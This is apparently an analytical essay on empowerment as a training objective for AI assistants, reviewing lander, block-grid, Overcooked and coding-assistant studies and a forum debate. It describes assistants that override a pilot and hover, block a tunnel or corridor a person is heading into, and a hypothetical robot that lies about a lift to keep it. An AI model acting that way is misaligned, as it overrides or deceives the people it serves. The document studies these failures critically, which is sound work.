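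The copilot received a reward for landing at the flags but could not see them. It knew the position and motion of the craft and the player's last 20 commands, so ordinary training pushed it to guess the goal from those commands. Du and colleagues compared this copilot with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. As a stand-in for empowerment, they used the variance of the lander's final position over ten random runs from each state. They multiplied it by a weight $c$ of 0.001, chosen after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

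The first tests paired both copilots with simulated pilots that each had a particular fault. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action landed about equally often with the ordinary copilot (38.4%) and the empowerment copilot (37.3%). A pilot that did nothing never landed alone, but landed in 5.9% of attempts with the ordinary copilot and 9.7% with the empowerment copilot.

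Then twenty people practised for 25 rounds and played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either copilot. The copilots kept learning during play. Players landed in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance alone ($p < 0.0001$).

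Du and colleagues also asked the players seven questions, answered on a seven-point scale. The empowerment copilot scored higher on making parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 against 5.55) and on giving players enough control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6). The difference in control would be significant on its own ($p = 0.025$), but asking more questions makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Correcting for this raises the $p$-value to 0.175. The difference in felt control may be real, but twenty people were not enough to establish it.

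The players' comments suggest why felt control is harder to show. They found that the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier and slower but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most of them made good use of this, since a steady craft is easier to bring to the flags. But the copilot, which was meant to widen what people could do, had done so by taking away some of their control. The variance measures where the craft could go, and the player and the copilot fly it together, so it does not show how much of that reach is under the player's control.

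The study shows that a small bonus for controllability improved a copilot that was already learning the task. It leaves open whether a machine can help people without any reward for reaching their goals, because both copilots earned a reward for landing at the flags. It also compared the two copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show how much better either was than flying alone.

### Learning from how a person acts

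Random runs become less useful as a problem grows. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues replaced them with neural networks that learn from how the person acts, and trained their assistant to maximise effective empowerment.

The method trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ takes the current state, the robot's action and the person's action.
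- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ takes the same things without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ takes a later state.

Multiplying two of these lists together number by number and adding up the results gives a single score for how well a moment and a later state fit together. Training takes a batch of $N$ moments, each paired with a state that really followed it. Write $x_i$ for the list that describes moment $i$ and $y_i$ for the list that describes the state that followed it. The networks learn by maximising

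$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right later state for a given moment from $N$ candidates, and the second is the probability of picking the right moment for a given later state. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the networks learn to tell real pairs from false ones. The training runs once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$.

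After enough training, each score is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how much more likely the later state is after this particular moment than in general. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the general likelihood, and what remains is the assistant's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^\top \psi(s^+)$$

Suppose someone turns left and ends up in the left-hand room. If the chance of her ending up there was 0.4 without knowing which way she turned, and 0.8 knowing that she turned left, the ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is one bit. Averaging this logarithm over many moments gives the mutual information between her actions and what follows. The assistant acts alongside the person, stores what happened, updates the three networks, and then adjusts its own policy to earn more of the reward. It repeats these steps until its policy settles.

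Myers and colleagues first tried this on the grid with blocks. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' older method but eventually did as well. With five, seven and ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version that took the most empowering action at each step without looking ahead did far worse than the full method.

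They then ran tests in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare soup in an awkward kitchen. A policy trained to imitate people played one cook, and the assistant played the other. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
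| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Reward inference, a form of goal inference, scored 39.24 in the Cramped Room, well below the 69.26 of a partner that moved at random. It did about as well as the random partner in the other two kitchens. Myers and colleagues don't examine why. In a tiny kitchen, a partner that is wrong about what the cook wants might keep getting in her way, while one that moves at random soon moves off.

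The older method did worse than random play in every kitchen, so the random partner is the more useful comparison for the new method, effective empowerment. The new method beat the random partner by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in the Cramped Room. These gains are solid but much smaller than the gains over the older method.

In one episode in Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A partner trained only to produce soup quickly might have filled the other pot instead. Following the cook's lead makes her choice of pot matter more, which is what the reward measures.

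Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this assistant with real people. They also list its need to learn by trial and error as a limitation, since a person would have to put up with it while it still performed badly. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour instead. It measures the influence of longer-lasting skills, and one of its baselines is the influence of single actions, which Myers and colleagues used. It aims to help a single agent explore, so it does not show that an assistant could learn this way.

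### When does more influence mean more of what someone wants?

An assistant can raise a person's influence without helping her, if the influence is over things she doesn't care about. Myers and colleagues address this with a theorem connecting effective empowerment to reward. It says that, under certain assumptions,

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}(\pi_H)$$

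Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the person earns with this assistant, averaged over all the things she might want and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ measures how closely her behaviour follows her reward, so a person with $\beta$ near zero acts almost at random. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

The theorem can be rearranged to give a lower bound on average reward, $\mathcal{J} \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$. If $\beta$ is 5 and effective empowerment is 0.25, average reward is at least 0.27. An assistant that raises effective empowerment raises this bound, but it may not raise the reward itself, which can be far above the bound. For example, someone who always takes the same door because it leads exactly where she wants to go has a high reward but zero effective empowerment.

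The reasoning behind the theorem is that if a person's actions are closely related to where she ends up in the long run, they must also carry a lot of information about what she wants. Someone who acts nearly at random reveals little about her goals, so informative actions are a sign that she is telling good moves from bad ones, which earns her reward.

The most demanding assumption is that all goals are equally likely. In the theorem, the person has a fixed amount of reward to spread over all the states of the world, and every way of spreading it has the same probability. For example, she is as likely to want the dishes on the floor as on the table. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. Making that correction requires some knowledge of what people want, which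 the method was meant to do without. And since the theorem's lower bound applies to an average over goals, the assistant could put one goal out of reach as long as the others gained enough.

The result depends on three other assumptions. The person must always be able to reach every state eventually, which rules out irreversible changes such as a broken vase. She must be noisily rational, as Sadigh's planner assumed drivers were. The horizon must also be very long, and in the proof it grows without limit. Because she can always reach every state, a single action then has no lasting effect on where she is. The remaining mutual information exists because her current action and her much later state both reflect the same goal. This is different from influence over the next few steps, which is what the experiments, with $\gamma = 0.9$, were about.

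Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a person who can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment, because bringing about different outcomes requires influence. For instance, if she can reliably get to any of ten floors in a building, her empowerment is at least $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can attain any of her goals.

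If a lift's buttons are wired to the wrong floors, each button still takes a passenger to a definite floor, so her empowerment stays at 3.32 bits. But if she follows the labels, she never gets where she wants, and her goal-attainment power collapses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this kind of rewiring leaves the information measures unchanged. They also prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface that gives people a great deal of control over things irrelevant to any goal they might have. In simulations of small random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best for the person only about half the time.

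The theorem of Myers and colleagues avoids the lift problem by assuming that the person knows what her actions do, so that she would soon learn which button goes where. This is reasonable for a lift she uses every day, but less so for new software, where much of the help people need is with finding out what the buttons do.

### Writing the predictable part of a program

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to coding assistants, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. (An LLM is a large language model.) They complained that existing assistants propose large blocks of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to search for the part that rests on a wrong assumption and repair it. They wanted an assistant that would stop before making such an assumption.

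The Empower method is based on the observation that typing predictable text gives a programmer very little influence over the final program. Someone who has written `for i in range(` will finish the line in one of a few ways, so it hardly matters whether she types the rest herself. The assistant should therefore write that part and leave her to write what comes after.

Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the program so far, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model works with. Let $\ell^H_{n+1}$ be the next token the programmer writes and $\ell^+$ the text at some later point. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the last two, and it can never exceed the uncertainty about her next token:

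$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \approx -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The last expression is computed with a language model $\hat\pi$, which gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave a high probability to what she wrote, the uncertainty was probably low, and so was her empowerment. A single token gives only a crude estimate of the uncertainty, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge.

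To build the training data, the method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and finds the longest continuation that the language model considers likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

The threshold $\eta$ requires the continuation as a whole to have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, which is about 0.8 when $\eta = 0.32$. Suppose the program was cut after `for i in range(`, and the model gives 0.95 to `n`, 0.98 to the closing bracket and colon, and 0.99 to the new line. Their combined probability is 0.92, so the continuation includes all three. If the next token is `total`, with a probability of 0.4, adding it would lower the combined probability to 0.37, so the continuation ends at the new line. Ellis and colleagues then train the assistant to produce these continuations and stop.

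This procedure needs no user ratings and no record of which suggestions people accepted. The assistant learns to copy examples selected using the empowerment argument and, unlike the earlier systems, is never rewarded for raising the programmer's influence.

The argument works better for deciding what to write than for deciding where to stop. When uncertainty is low, the next token gives the programmer little influence, but high uncertainty shows only that her influence could be high. A language model can't predict whether she will call a variable `total` or `result`, for example, but the program will work the same either way. The assistant stops there as readily as at a decision that matters. Immediate choice has the same weakness.

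Empower also relies heavily on predicting what the person will do, although Ellis and colleagues say it does not try to infer her goal. The language model that selects the training examples serves as a model of the person, and the assistant's instructions even include "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". The merging car predicted the driver's braking in order to cause it, whereas Empower predicts what the programmer was about to type and saves her from typing it. But the prediction reflects what programmers usually write, so a programmer who wants something unusual will get suggestions that lead back to the usual thing.

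### Simulated programmers and real ones

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on simulated programmers. A language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The tasks were 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test.

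The table shows the percentage of problems passed with three assistants, each a fairly small language model. It compares Empower with the same model trained to write the next 20 tokens, and with the best baseline in each case.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
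| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every row. Its lead ranged from very large to slight, and in the fifth row it was two percentage points, about the size of the standard error. The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over the model trained on a fixed number of tokens, but the gains in the detailed results average 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama one. Only the fourth row, with a gain of 191%, comes close to the abstract's figure.

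The researchers also wanted a score that accounts for the effort of checking suggestions, so they devised a discounted pass rate:

$$\text{DPR} = 1_{\text{correct}} \cdot 0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

A failed program scores zero. A correct program scores $0.999^{140} = 0.87$ if the programmer read 400 suggested tokens and wrote 200 herself. Empower also came first on this score. Acceptance rate alone would have been misleading. When the Llama model simulated the programmer, a baseline whose suggestions stopped at ten tokens had the highest acceptance rate with all three assistants but produced fewer correct programs.

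Two features of the set-up probably make the method look better than it is. The "human" programs in the training data were attempts by the same language model that later played the programmer, so the assistant had learned to predict the programmer it was helping. The results table also has no row for the simulated programmer working alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from useful suggestions and how much from having fewer bad ones.

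The study with people avoids the first of these problems. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two short Python tasks, simulating either a player walking around a grid with lava or a keyboard with peculiar keys. They spent 25 minutes on the task alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was the Llama 8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

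Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would most enjoy using Empower ($p = 0.015$). That $p$-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only whether Empower was better. A two-sided test gives 0.03. Participants also chose which assistant made more relevant suggestions, and 61% chose Empower, which could easily be chance.

In the typing logs, Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other assistant's 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, but because Empower made fewer, they accepted roughly 17 each from Empower and 21 from the other. They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.91 with the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues count this as a success, and 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete less with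 Empower. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, though, people deleted more with Empower, 22% compared with 16%.

People liked an assistant that interrupted them less, and they accepted its suggestions somewhat more readily. The study doesn't establish that they programmed better. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants finished more of the task or finished it sooner, and participants had already worked alone on the same problem for 25 minutes before using either assistant. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of stopping at a decision. The version people used had a threshold of $\eta = 4$, chosen after a pilot study, which allows any continuation with a probability above one in sixteen. That is much looser than the 0.8 in the simulations. An assistant that made fewer, shorter suggestions for some other reason might have pleased people just as much.

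What users prefer is also a doubtful guide to whether they have more control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of disempowerment. This objection applies only weakly to programmers choosing between two autocomplete tools, who are in a much less delicate position. It would apply strongly if designers tested an assistant that gives relationship advice by asking users which version they enjoyed.

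*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) describes a coding assistant with a rule similar to Ellis and colleagues' rule of stopping where the assistant is unsure. It leaves a placeholder where it is uncertain and writes the code around it. Its threshold also depends on entropy, but the researchers derived it by minimising editing effort and did not mention empowerment. In a test on 1.8 million real interactions, the system cut the time and the number of actions that people spent on editing by 31% to 37%. The test did not repeat Ellis and colleagues' experiment, but it is much stronger evidence than an 18-person study that programmers benefit when an assistant leaves the uncertain parts to them. Because designers can reach nearly the same rule by considering only saved effort, the rule's success is not much evidence for empowerment as an objective.

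Ellis and colleagues designed their assistant to stay silent at decisions because questions break people's concentration, but this means the programmer isn't told that there is a decision to make. The tool in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) instead presents design decisions to the programmer and records her choices. The researchers asked participants to describe how their programs behaved and compared the descriptions with the code. People who had used Aporia were significantly more accurate than people who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

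## What happens when a person wants to give up options?

When a programmer settles a design question, she gives up most of the other ways she could have written that part. She doesn't count this as a loss, because she wanted a finished program. Reaching a goal usually narrows what a person can do next, at least for a while, and a machine that scores outcomes by the options they leave her treats that narrowing as a loss.

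### Goals that cost options

Du and colleagues describe empowerment as an objective that preserves a person's ability to reach any eventual state. But in their spacecraft game, a copilot that gave empowerment too much weight overrode the player's commands and hovered, preventing the landing the player wanted.

The cause is that a landing earns its reward once and ends the round, while the empowerment bonus arrives at every step. The bonus is large for a craft hovering steadily, because it could end up in many different places over the next few moments. As an invented example, suppose a landing earns 100 points and a hovering craft has a variance of 20 at each step. If the bonus has a weight of 0.001, hovering through a round of 1,000 steps adds 20 points, so the copilot scores higher by landing. With a weight of 0.01, hovering adds 200 points, so the copilot scores higher by staying up.

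Up to a point, the same tendency helped, because a heavier weight on empowerment made the copilot prioritize steadying the craft. But Du and colleagues concluded that the copilot still needed its reward for landing, since a copilot rewarded mostly for empowerment might prevent landing altogether. When reviewers asked for a setting where the measure would be misleading, Du and colleagues gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by losing empowerment.

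Commitments between people can also mean giving up options. A couple who have a child have less money and fewer free evenings for years, yet many would not call the decision a mistake. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter instead of prescribing an outcome. An assistant that tried to protect the parents' own options in the same way might have advised them against having the child. The paper's theorem linking empowerment to reward does not apply here, because it assumes that changes are reversible, and parents cannot go back to being childless.

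### An assistant at the mouth of a tunnel

Suppose a woman stands in an open hall. In one move she can step to any of the eight cells around her or stay where she is, so she can reach nine cells. One of them is the mouth of a tunnel, and inside the tunnel she can only go forward or stay put. An assistant can close the tunnel, and its reward is the sum of her empowerment over the next five steps.

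| Where she is | Cells within one move | Empowerment | Total over five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, tunnel open | 9 | 3.17 bits | 15.85 |
| In the hall, tunnel closed | 8 | 3 bits | 15 |
| In the tunnel | 2 | 1 bit | 5 |

For simplicity, suppose she either goes in at once or stays by the entrance for all five steps. Let $p$ be the probability that she goes in. If the assistant leaves the tunnel open, it can expect

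$$15.85\,(1-p) + 5p = 15.85 - 10.85\,p$$

If the assistant closes the tunnel, it gets 15. Closing is better when $p$ is greater than $0.85/10.85$, or about 8%. At $p = 0.5$, the assistant expects 10.4 with the tunnel open, so it gains 4.6 by closing it. If the assistant is certain that she wants to go in, it gains 10 by closing the tunnel.

An assistant with no idea what she wants would leave the tunnel alone if it thought she had less than an 8% chance of entering. As it gathers evidence that she is heading for the tunnel, its reason to stop her gets stronger. This problem arises because the assistant's score adds up over the situations she ends up in, so her own choices can lower it.

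Other measures have the same problem. Goal-attainment power gives the same figures if the nine cells and the tunnel are her possible goals, every move succeeds and delay carries no penalty. Effective empowerment depends on how she behaves, but it too can be higher when the assistant blocks her. If she always walks straight into the tunnel, her move carries no information and she scores zero for it. If the assistant closes the tunnel and she then wanders aimlessly in frustration, choosing evenly among the eight remaining cells, she scores 3 bits.

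Franzmeyer and colleagues saw an assistant do much the same thing in an experiment. A simulated person on a small grid was heading for an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor and needed no help to reach it. The assistant was rewarded for the variety of states she could go on to reach. When it looked only a short way ahead but gave later moments a lot of weight, it stood in the entrance and kept her out, because she would have had less choice inside. When it looked far enough ahead and gave later moments a lot of weight, it moved to a distant cell and left the corridor clear.

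Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method on the same grid at every look-ahead from one to twelve steps. In a second test, the assistant had to hold a door open for the person. The method held the door at look-aheads of two to five steps and left the corridor clear at one and two, so only a look-ahead of two steps passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the version of the measure they ran mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the person's, so the comparison may favor their own method. It still suggests that the results can be very sensitive to the look-ahead, even on a tiny grid where repeated runs gave the same result.

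The long look-ahead probably worked because the person could walk out of the corridor again. Suppose the assistant in the hall looks far enough ahead to cover the whole building, which has 62 cells in the hall and 2 in the tunnel. From the hall she can reach all 64 cells, which is 6 bits. If she can come back out of the tunnel, she also has 6 bits inside it. Closing it would cut her to 5.95 bits, so the assistant leaves it open. If the tunnel is one-way, she has only 1 bit inside it, and closing it raises her expected empowerment once the chance of her entering passes about 1%. Looking further ahead therefore stops the assistant from blocking visits she can reverse, but makes it more likely to block irreversible decisions.

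### When are options worth having?

Economists have studied why anyone would value options they may never use. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered a person who picks a menu now and chooses something from it later. He assumed that she never likes a menu less than a smaller menu contained in it. He also assumed that if adding certain items to a menu brings her no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. He proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were unsure what she will want when the time comes:

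$$v(M) = \sum_{s} \max_{z \in M} U(z, s)$$

Here $M$ is the menu, $z$ is an item on it, $s$ is one of the tastes she might turn out to have, and $U(z,s)$ is how much she would value the item if she had that taste. Suppose she is booking a table for next week. With one taste she would value steak at 4 and fish at 1, and with the other she would value steak at 1 and fish at 4. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth $4 + 1 = 5$ to her, and one that serves both is worth $4 + 4 = 8$. If she knows she will want steak, only the first taste remains, so both restaurants are worth 4 and the fish adds nothing.

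When nothing is random, empowerment is a special case of this. Suppose there is one possible taste for each place she could go, and in that taste she values that place at 1 and every other at 0. Then $v(M)$ is the number of places on the menu, and its logarithm is her empowerment. So the measure suits a helper who has no idea what somebody wants and has to treat every outcome as equally likely to be the one they want. The assistant in the hall is in this position before she moves. Once she is walking towards the tunnel, most of the other tastes have become unlikely, and an assistant that still counts them equally is ignoring evidence.

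Kreps's formula also differs from the assistant's reward in that it doesn't count her choice as a loss. A menu is valuable in the formula because she will choose from it, so ordering the steak doesn't subtract the value of having had the fish as an option. The assistant's reward is calculated again from the options she has left after choosing, so it drops when she orders.

People sometimes want fewer options because they are unsure how they will feel later. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Kreps's first assumption rules out this preference for a smaller menu. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers a savings account they could not draw on until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest,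 so the lock was its only special feature. Of the customers offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

An assistant that increased a customer's options this week would help her get round the lock. One that looked a year ahead might support the lock, since she would have more money to spend by then. The best-known defence of empowerment as an aim for powerful AI relies on a similar long view.

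### Does power stand in for what people want?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, defended human empowerment as an objective in a debate on an online forum. Money, health, knowledge and friends will probably help a person get whatever she turns out to want decades from now. An AI planning far enough ahead on her behalf would therefore take much the same early steps whatever her goals were. Cannell claims that the plan that maximises her power comes to match the plan that maximises her satisfaction as the discount on the future approaches zero. This would spare designers the very hard job of teaching a machine everything that people value.

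He also argued from uncertainty about people's values. Those values change, and a small error in a model of them grows the further ahead the model predicts. An AI that accounted for this would be unsure which of a huge number of possible goals a person might have, and the best plan across all of them would be to keep the person capable. This is close to the special case of Kreps's formula in which the person might want anything.

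Cannell thought the hovering spacecraft proved little because the game is too short. A real pilot has limited fuel, dies in a crash and has years of her mission ahead of her after landing, so a copilot that looked that far ahead would land. He is right about the spacecraft, since hovering until the fuel runs out leaves the pilot with few options. But his answer depends on landing leading to more options later, and having a child or going through a one-way tunnel may not do that.

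Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that power is only a means. People want fun, beauty, friendship and much else for their own sake, and they want power largely to get these things. An AI that aimed to make people powerful in the future would have reason to discourage them from spending that power. Suppose a woman saves for thirty years to buy a boat. Until she buys it, an AI that maximised her wealth would be an excellent adviser, because she behaves just like someone who loves saving. When she is ready to buy, the AI would advise her to wait, and its score would be even more secure if she stopped wanting the boat.

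Byrnes went further, arguing that a person who has power now is free to give it up, which would leave her with less power later. An AI that always wanted her to have power later would therefore never let her have it.

He also doubted that the pleasant things that come with power would survive an AI that was very good at maximising it. Trust and friendship currently make people more capable, because friends help each other and partners keep their word. But an automatic system of contracts might one day coordinate people better, and a powerful AI with this aim would then have no reason to preserve trust. Cannell replied that a sensible design would learn some human wants directly and limit how far the AI could change people.

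Other commenters gave everyday examples. A tourist pays to go deep underwater in a submarine, where she can do very little, and a protester ties himself to a tree. Cannell answered that many such choices exchange one kind of power for another, since the tourist comes home with knowledge and a story that her friends will want to hear. This may be true of some tourists, but explaining choices this way makes the theory hard to test, because almost any pleasure can count as improving someone's social standing.

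The hardest case was suicide. One commenter imagined somebody who, after five hundred years of adventures, decides that she has lived long enough. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would try to keep her alive, and saw this as a point in the theory's favour. He argued that most people who want to die would rather be free of their suffering, so an AI that shared human values would prevent suicide too. His example was a man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour, and whose earlier self would have wanted someone to step in. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the right choice. The tumour example is a persuasive case for intervening because of what the man used to want, so it doesn't support overruling a person who has thought about her decision for years and has not changed her mind.

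Cannell conceded that some choices, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, give up long-term power for pleasure, and that an AI maximising power would always oppose the meal. He said empowerment approximates only people's long-term wants. He proposed that the AI learn short-term wants directly, which he thought much easier than learning long-term ones, and use empowerment for the rest.

Byrnes welcomed the addition but suspected that, if the AI learned enough about what people want, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that cared about people's flourishing would give them power anyway, because it would understand what power is for. He seems right about people's ultimate goals, and Cannell's concession about short-term wants, such as a meal, should extend to some long-term ones, such as parenthood. People who want children don't usually want them as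 a way of keeping their options open. Cannell's case is much stronger as advice for a helper who doesn't yet know what somebody wants.

### Keeping the measure and limiting the damage

The simplest fix is to give empowerment a low weight, as Du and colleagues did. This works only if the rest of the reward includes something the person wants. Their copilot's reward for landing already included the player's goal. An assistant otherwise rewarded only for avoiding collisions would still close the tunnel at any empowerment weight above zero, since nothing in its reward would favour letting her in.

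Suppose the woman in the hall is certain to go in, and the assistant earns 1 point if she reaches what she wants there. Closing the tunnel gains the assistant 10 bits over five steps, so it will leave the tunnel open only if the weight on each bit is below 0.1. If she will be inside for fifty steps, closing the tunnel gains 100 bits and the weight has to be below 0.01, so a weight that suits a short commitment can be too high for a long one. Discounting later steps would limit the total. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the assistant can never gain more than 20 bits, and any weight below 0.05 is low enough. But that assistant mostly ignores anything more than a few dozen steps away, and Cannell's defence depends on it taking a long view.

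Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a constrained problem instead of an open-ended one. One way to do this would be to require a minimum level of choice. With a minimum of 1 bit, the assistant would have no reason to close the tunnel, but with a minimum of 2 bits it would. Under such a rule, the assistant would allow any small reduction in a person's options but block large ones, even though large commitments often matter most to people.

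Another repair is to measure people's power at a fixed date. Cannell suggested that an AI could aim for people to have as much power as possible in, say, 2048, and not care how they spend it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove his particular objection, because the "later" would actually arrive. But it doesn't help someone who wants to commit herself before then. If the assistant in the hall scores her options only at the fifth step, the tunnel leaves her with 1 bit instead of 3.17, and closing it still raises the expected score if the chance that she will enter it is above about 8%. After the date, the assistant has no reason to help her. Cannell proposed replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, but every moment would then be followed by a later one that also counts, so the original objection returns unless the AI has also learned her short-term wants.

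Choosing the date or horizon is itself difficult. A commenter on Cannell's argument pointed out that a short horizon makes an assistant hover over its user, while a long one makes it hoard the user's money.

The most promising fix is an assistant that widens a person's options while her goal is unclear and switches to goal inference once she commits herself. In Kreps's terms, the assistant would stop counting tastes that her behaviour had ruled out. Du and colleagues proposed combining the two methods in future work, though the switch they described for their block-moving assistant was in the opposite order, from goal inference to empowerment.

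It is difficult for the assistant to tell when she has committed herself. Suppose it switched only when it was 90% sure. Closing the tunnel becomes worthwhile at 8%, so the assistant would close it while still thinking she probably didn't want to go in. She could then no longer show her commitment by entering, and would be left waiting at the entrance, much as the simulated person waited beside the block on her goal. To avoid this, the assistant would have to switch before it had much evidence, and it would then spend a lot of its time helping people towards things they were only considering. Cannell's critic, who suggested a separate module to detect commitment, expected the module to cause problems of its own.

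Du and colleagues' copilot was already a loose hybrid, since its reward for landing pushed it to guess the player's goal from their commands. Its success with real players is some evidence for mixing the two aims, though the designers knew in advance what kind of goal the player had.

A simple rule could solve part of the problem. If the assistant in the hall may open things but never close them, it can't shut the tunnel, regardless of its score. But the same rule would disable the copilot, which helps the player land by overriding her commands.

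## Which incentives to manipulate disappear, and which come back?

A rule against closing things would stop an assistant from shutting the tunnel, but not from telling someone that the tunnel is flooded. Whether the assistant would gain by saying so depends on how designers compute its score. Empowerment in its original form removes one of the main reasons a machine could have for influencing a person's choices.

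### What the maximum removes

The reward of the steering car and the definition of empowerment look like this side by side:

$$R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

The driver's response, $u_H^*$, is an input to the car's reward, so the car can raise its score by changing what she does. The formula on the right doesn't depend on what a person actually does, because the probabilities $p(A\mid s)$ are hypothetical. With doors B and C open, a woman has 1.58 bits whether she takes C nine times in ten, never leaves the room, or is talked into B. As long as her situation stays fixed, a machine gains nothing by changing her choice.

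Philippe Capdepuy made the same point in a 2011 thesis on empowerment: "The actual controller of the agent is not considered" (quoted in Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*). Goal-attainment power shares part of this property. It adds up a person's chances of reaching each goal on the list, so it doesn't depend on her actual goal, and a machine gains nothing by persuading her to want something easier. It still depends on how she would pursue each goal.

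An empowerment bonus can fail to reward deception without penalizing it. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for speed plus a bonus for human empowerment, as in the method of Du and colleagues. It tells a woman that the lift is out of order so that it can have the lift to itself. Her empowerment, computed from the physical facts, is unchanged because the lift can still take her to every floor. The robot arrives sooner and keeps its full bonus, whereas locking her out of the lift would have lowered its score.

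The argument also covers only a single fixed situation and the exact formula with the maximum in it. But machines act over time, and researchers have changed the formula to make it easier to compute or closer to what people care about. An incentive to manipulate can then come back in several ways. Some appear in the work of researchers who propose these measures, and others follow from the definitions.

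| How the machine could gain | Measures affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Getting someone to go where there are more options | All of them, when the reward adds up over time | The definitions. Franzmeyer and colleagues saw an assistant block a corridor for this reason |
| Unsettling a firm preference | Effective empowerment, entropic choice, immediate choice | The definitions |
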